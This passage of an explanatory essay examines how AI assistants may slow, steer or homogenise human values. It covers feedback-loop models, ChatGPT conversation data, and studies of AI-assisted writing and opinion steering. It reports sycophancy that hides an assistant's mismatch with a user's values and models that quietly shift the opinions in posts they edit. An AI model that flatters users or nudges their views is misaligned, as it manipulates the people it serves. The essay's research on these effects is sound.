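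A more worrying version lets people's values influence E, as when laws follow public opinion. Suppose outside conditions would move E by 0.002 per step, but institutions also close 5% of the gap between E and people's average values. E then moves at half its former speed if assistants have no pull on people's values, a third if the pull has a strength of 0.1, and a seventh at 0.5. Because society is changing more slowly, Nadia's lag at 0.5 is only about 0.034. She would seem well adapted to a researcher who compared her with the society around her.

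Another extension covers sycophancy, which makes an assistant seem closer to the user's values than it is. If the true gap were 0.5, Nadia would use the assistant 29% of the time, or 78% if sycophancy hid 80% of the penalty for the mismatch. But the equations keep α the same however often she uses it, so in this version sycophancy makes her delegate more without changing her values any further.

### Whether people should keep up with their environment

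The model assumes that the environment determines which values are best for people, so it counts any failure to adapt to it as a loss. Suppose a government introduces constant surveillance. People who stop minding it will do better, and an assistant that reminds them why they objected will lower their score. Rosa, who came to think that school wasn't for women like her, had adapted very well by this measure. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't separate helpful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights, and that holding people to their earlier values could sometimes protect them.

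The model also assumes that assistants pull people towards their past. This is plausible for an assistant with a long memory and an outdated profile. But the chatbots that briefly made people more focused on ambition in the study by Rahman and colleagues had no such record, so they must have pulled people towards something else. The model also leaves out that an assistant could help Nadia notice changes around her sooner, which would increase w, and it gives the pull itself no benefits. So its theorem that people do best as the pull approaches zero follows almost directly from its assumptions.

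### Hearing your own opinion back

In this model, Nadia's assistant learns only from her. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers many people who share one AI adviser. Suppose Nadia tells the adviser that nurses are badly paid, and it later tells her that people generally say so. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own remark. She becomes surer and says so, and the adviser counts her opinion again.

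In their mathematical model, n users and the adviser estimate an unknown quantity. The adviser gives each user's report a weight p, and users give the adviser's report a weight q, where 1 means accepting the report at its stated level of confidence. If

n × p × q > 1

the group is certain not to reach the truth, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 users and q at 0.25, a p of 0.05 gives 1.25, so the group goes wrong. A p of 0.03 gives 0.75, and the group finds the right answer.

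The threshold looks very easy to cross with millions of users if the adviser's trust in each one stays fixed as the group grows. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. If the adviser did the same, giving each user a weight of 1/n, n would cancel out, and the group would go wrong only if users gave the adviser's report more than its full stated weight. The result concerns questions with a true answer. On questions of value, the same loop could make people more certain and more alike, but there may be no independent fact to show that they had gone wrong.

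The researchers also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulations covered four political and social opinions from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people updated their views. On all four topics they converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. Some convergence was almost inevitable, since the people had been told how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence. Their convergence at an extreme is more surprising, because simple averaging would have left them near the middle.

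For evidence from real users, the team analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in people's messages. This diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

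Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why diversity fell at those dates. New versions may have attracted different tasks. The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, not which side they take. If two users who had been asking about different issues both started asking about abortion, diversity would fall even if they disagreed about it.

### More similar writing

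There is better evidence that AI makes what people *write* more alike. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals and then edit AI versions until these reflected their opinions. Over 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. Ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of 29 attributes, such as how confident the writer seemed. Writers also seemed more extreme in these paragraphs, by 4.5 points out of 100. Most writers disliked the idea of coming across this way, yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version 63% of the time. In a follow-up, warnings about the distortion made no reliable difference.

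The same thing has happened outside the laboratory. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool that drafts petitions eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared the countries and found that access to the tool made petitions 23% more similar on average, but no more likely to attract signatures. The similarity could reflect shared wording as much as shared opinions. But arguments can converge too. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays on the same public debates and found that models relied on fewer main arguments than human writers did.

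None of these studies shows that people have come to *hold* more similar views. But AI can still shape the values it is aligned to, because developers learn those values from what people write. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that people absorb the models' common phrases and ideas into their own expression, which would reinforce the effect.

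### Towards the developers' views

AI might also move values too quickly, or towards whatever its developers prefer. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions expressed in a consistent direction, for example towards feminism and against atheism.

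The researchers then modelled a network where people read each other's posts only after an AI has edited them. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is fully in favour of schools using AI, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1. The first posts then read as 0.55. If people give their original opinion 20% of the weight and what they read 80%, the average opinion eventually reaches about 0.64, a total shift nearly three times as large as the first edit.

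A platform can influence the direction too. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts, and found that its explanations supported the post's position more often when the post opposed abortion rights than when it favoured them. They traced this to a single one-sentence guideline in X's instructions, which doesn't show that X intended the result.

Tomašev and colleagues explore a similar risk by adding a fixed set of developer values to their model. Suppose two communities' circumstances call for opposite values, +1 and −1, the developer's values are at 0, and the assistant gives the developer's values as much weight as the user's. With a strength of 0.1 and the weights used for Nadia, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never talk to each other. At a strength of 0.5, they end up at about +0.17 and −0.17.

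The evidence that AI pushes opinions in particular directions is stronger than the evidence that it slows change. The experiments with chatbots and feeds measured such pushes directly, whereas the case for value lock-in relies mostly on models and the ambiguous data on ChatGPT use. Assistants could also do both, by moving people quickly towards one set of values and then keeping them there.

### Updating, variety and a record from before

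One safeguard is to update systems' aims more often. At a strength of 0.5, raising the assistant's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce Nadia's lag from 0.24 to 0.08. For societies, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) warns that if developers must repeat all of training whenever values change, the cost will lead them to delay or skip it. It proposes a method that reuses the expensive parts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says that the company revises the Model Spec in response to feedback and experience.

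Updating helps when systems are out of date, but it can also carry an earlier system's influence into the next one's aims. In the data-handling example, the developer completed the loop by updating conscientiously. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening an assistant's pull whenever its user falls behind the environment. But some person or company would have to decide what the environment requires, and would gain a great deal of influence over everyone else's values.

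Another safeguard is to use several different systems, so that no single bias reaches everyone. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that people's work became less diverse as more of them shared one AI agent, and that more varied agents helped preserve diversity. But buying from different companies may not provide that variety. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT never produced significant distortions in opposite directions, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across five families of models. Systems would have to differ in what they learn from and in the principles they follow. Contact with people who disagree might also help. The simulation in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) suggests that a model has more influence on people who hear fewer different views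 from others, though nobody has tested this on real groups.

Developers could also record people's values before releasing a new system to them. With a staggered release like the one at Change.org, developers could then compare people who had the system with people still waiting for it. They would still have to judge whether any difference in values came from good information or from a slanted default.

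Recording where answers and texts came from would also help. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to give less weight to reports that only repeat an AI's earlier output. In simulated loops where people passed on such reports without adding evidence, this reduced drift and related errors by about 65% to 91%. But real text rarely comes with a record of its origins, and someone who agrees with an AI's argument after thinking hard about it has done more than repeat it.

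A record of earlier values is useful for comparison but would make a poor alignment target. If developers in 2046 trained their systems to match the values people expressed in 2026, they would cause the lock-in that the record was meant to help them detect.
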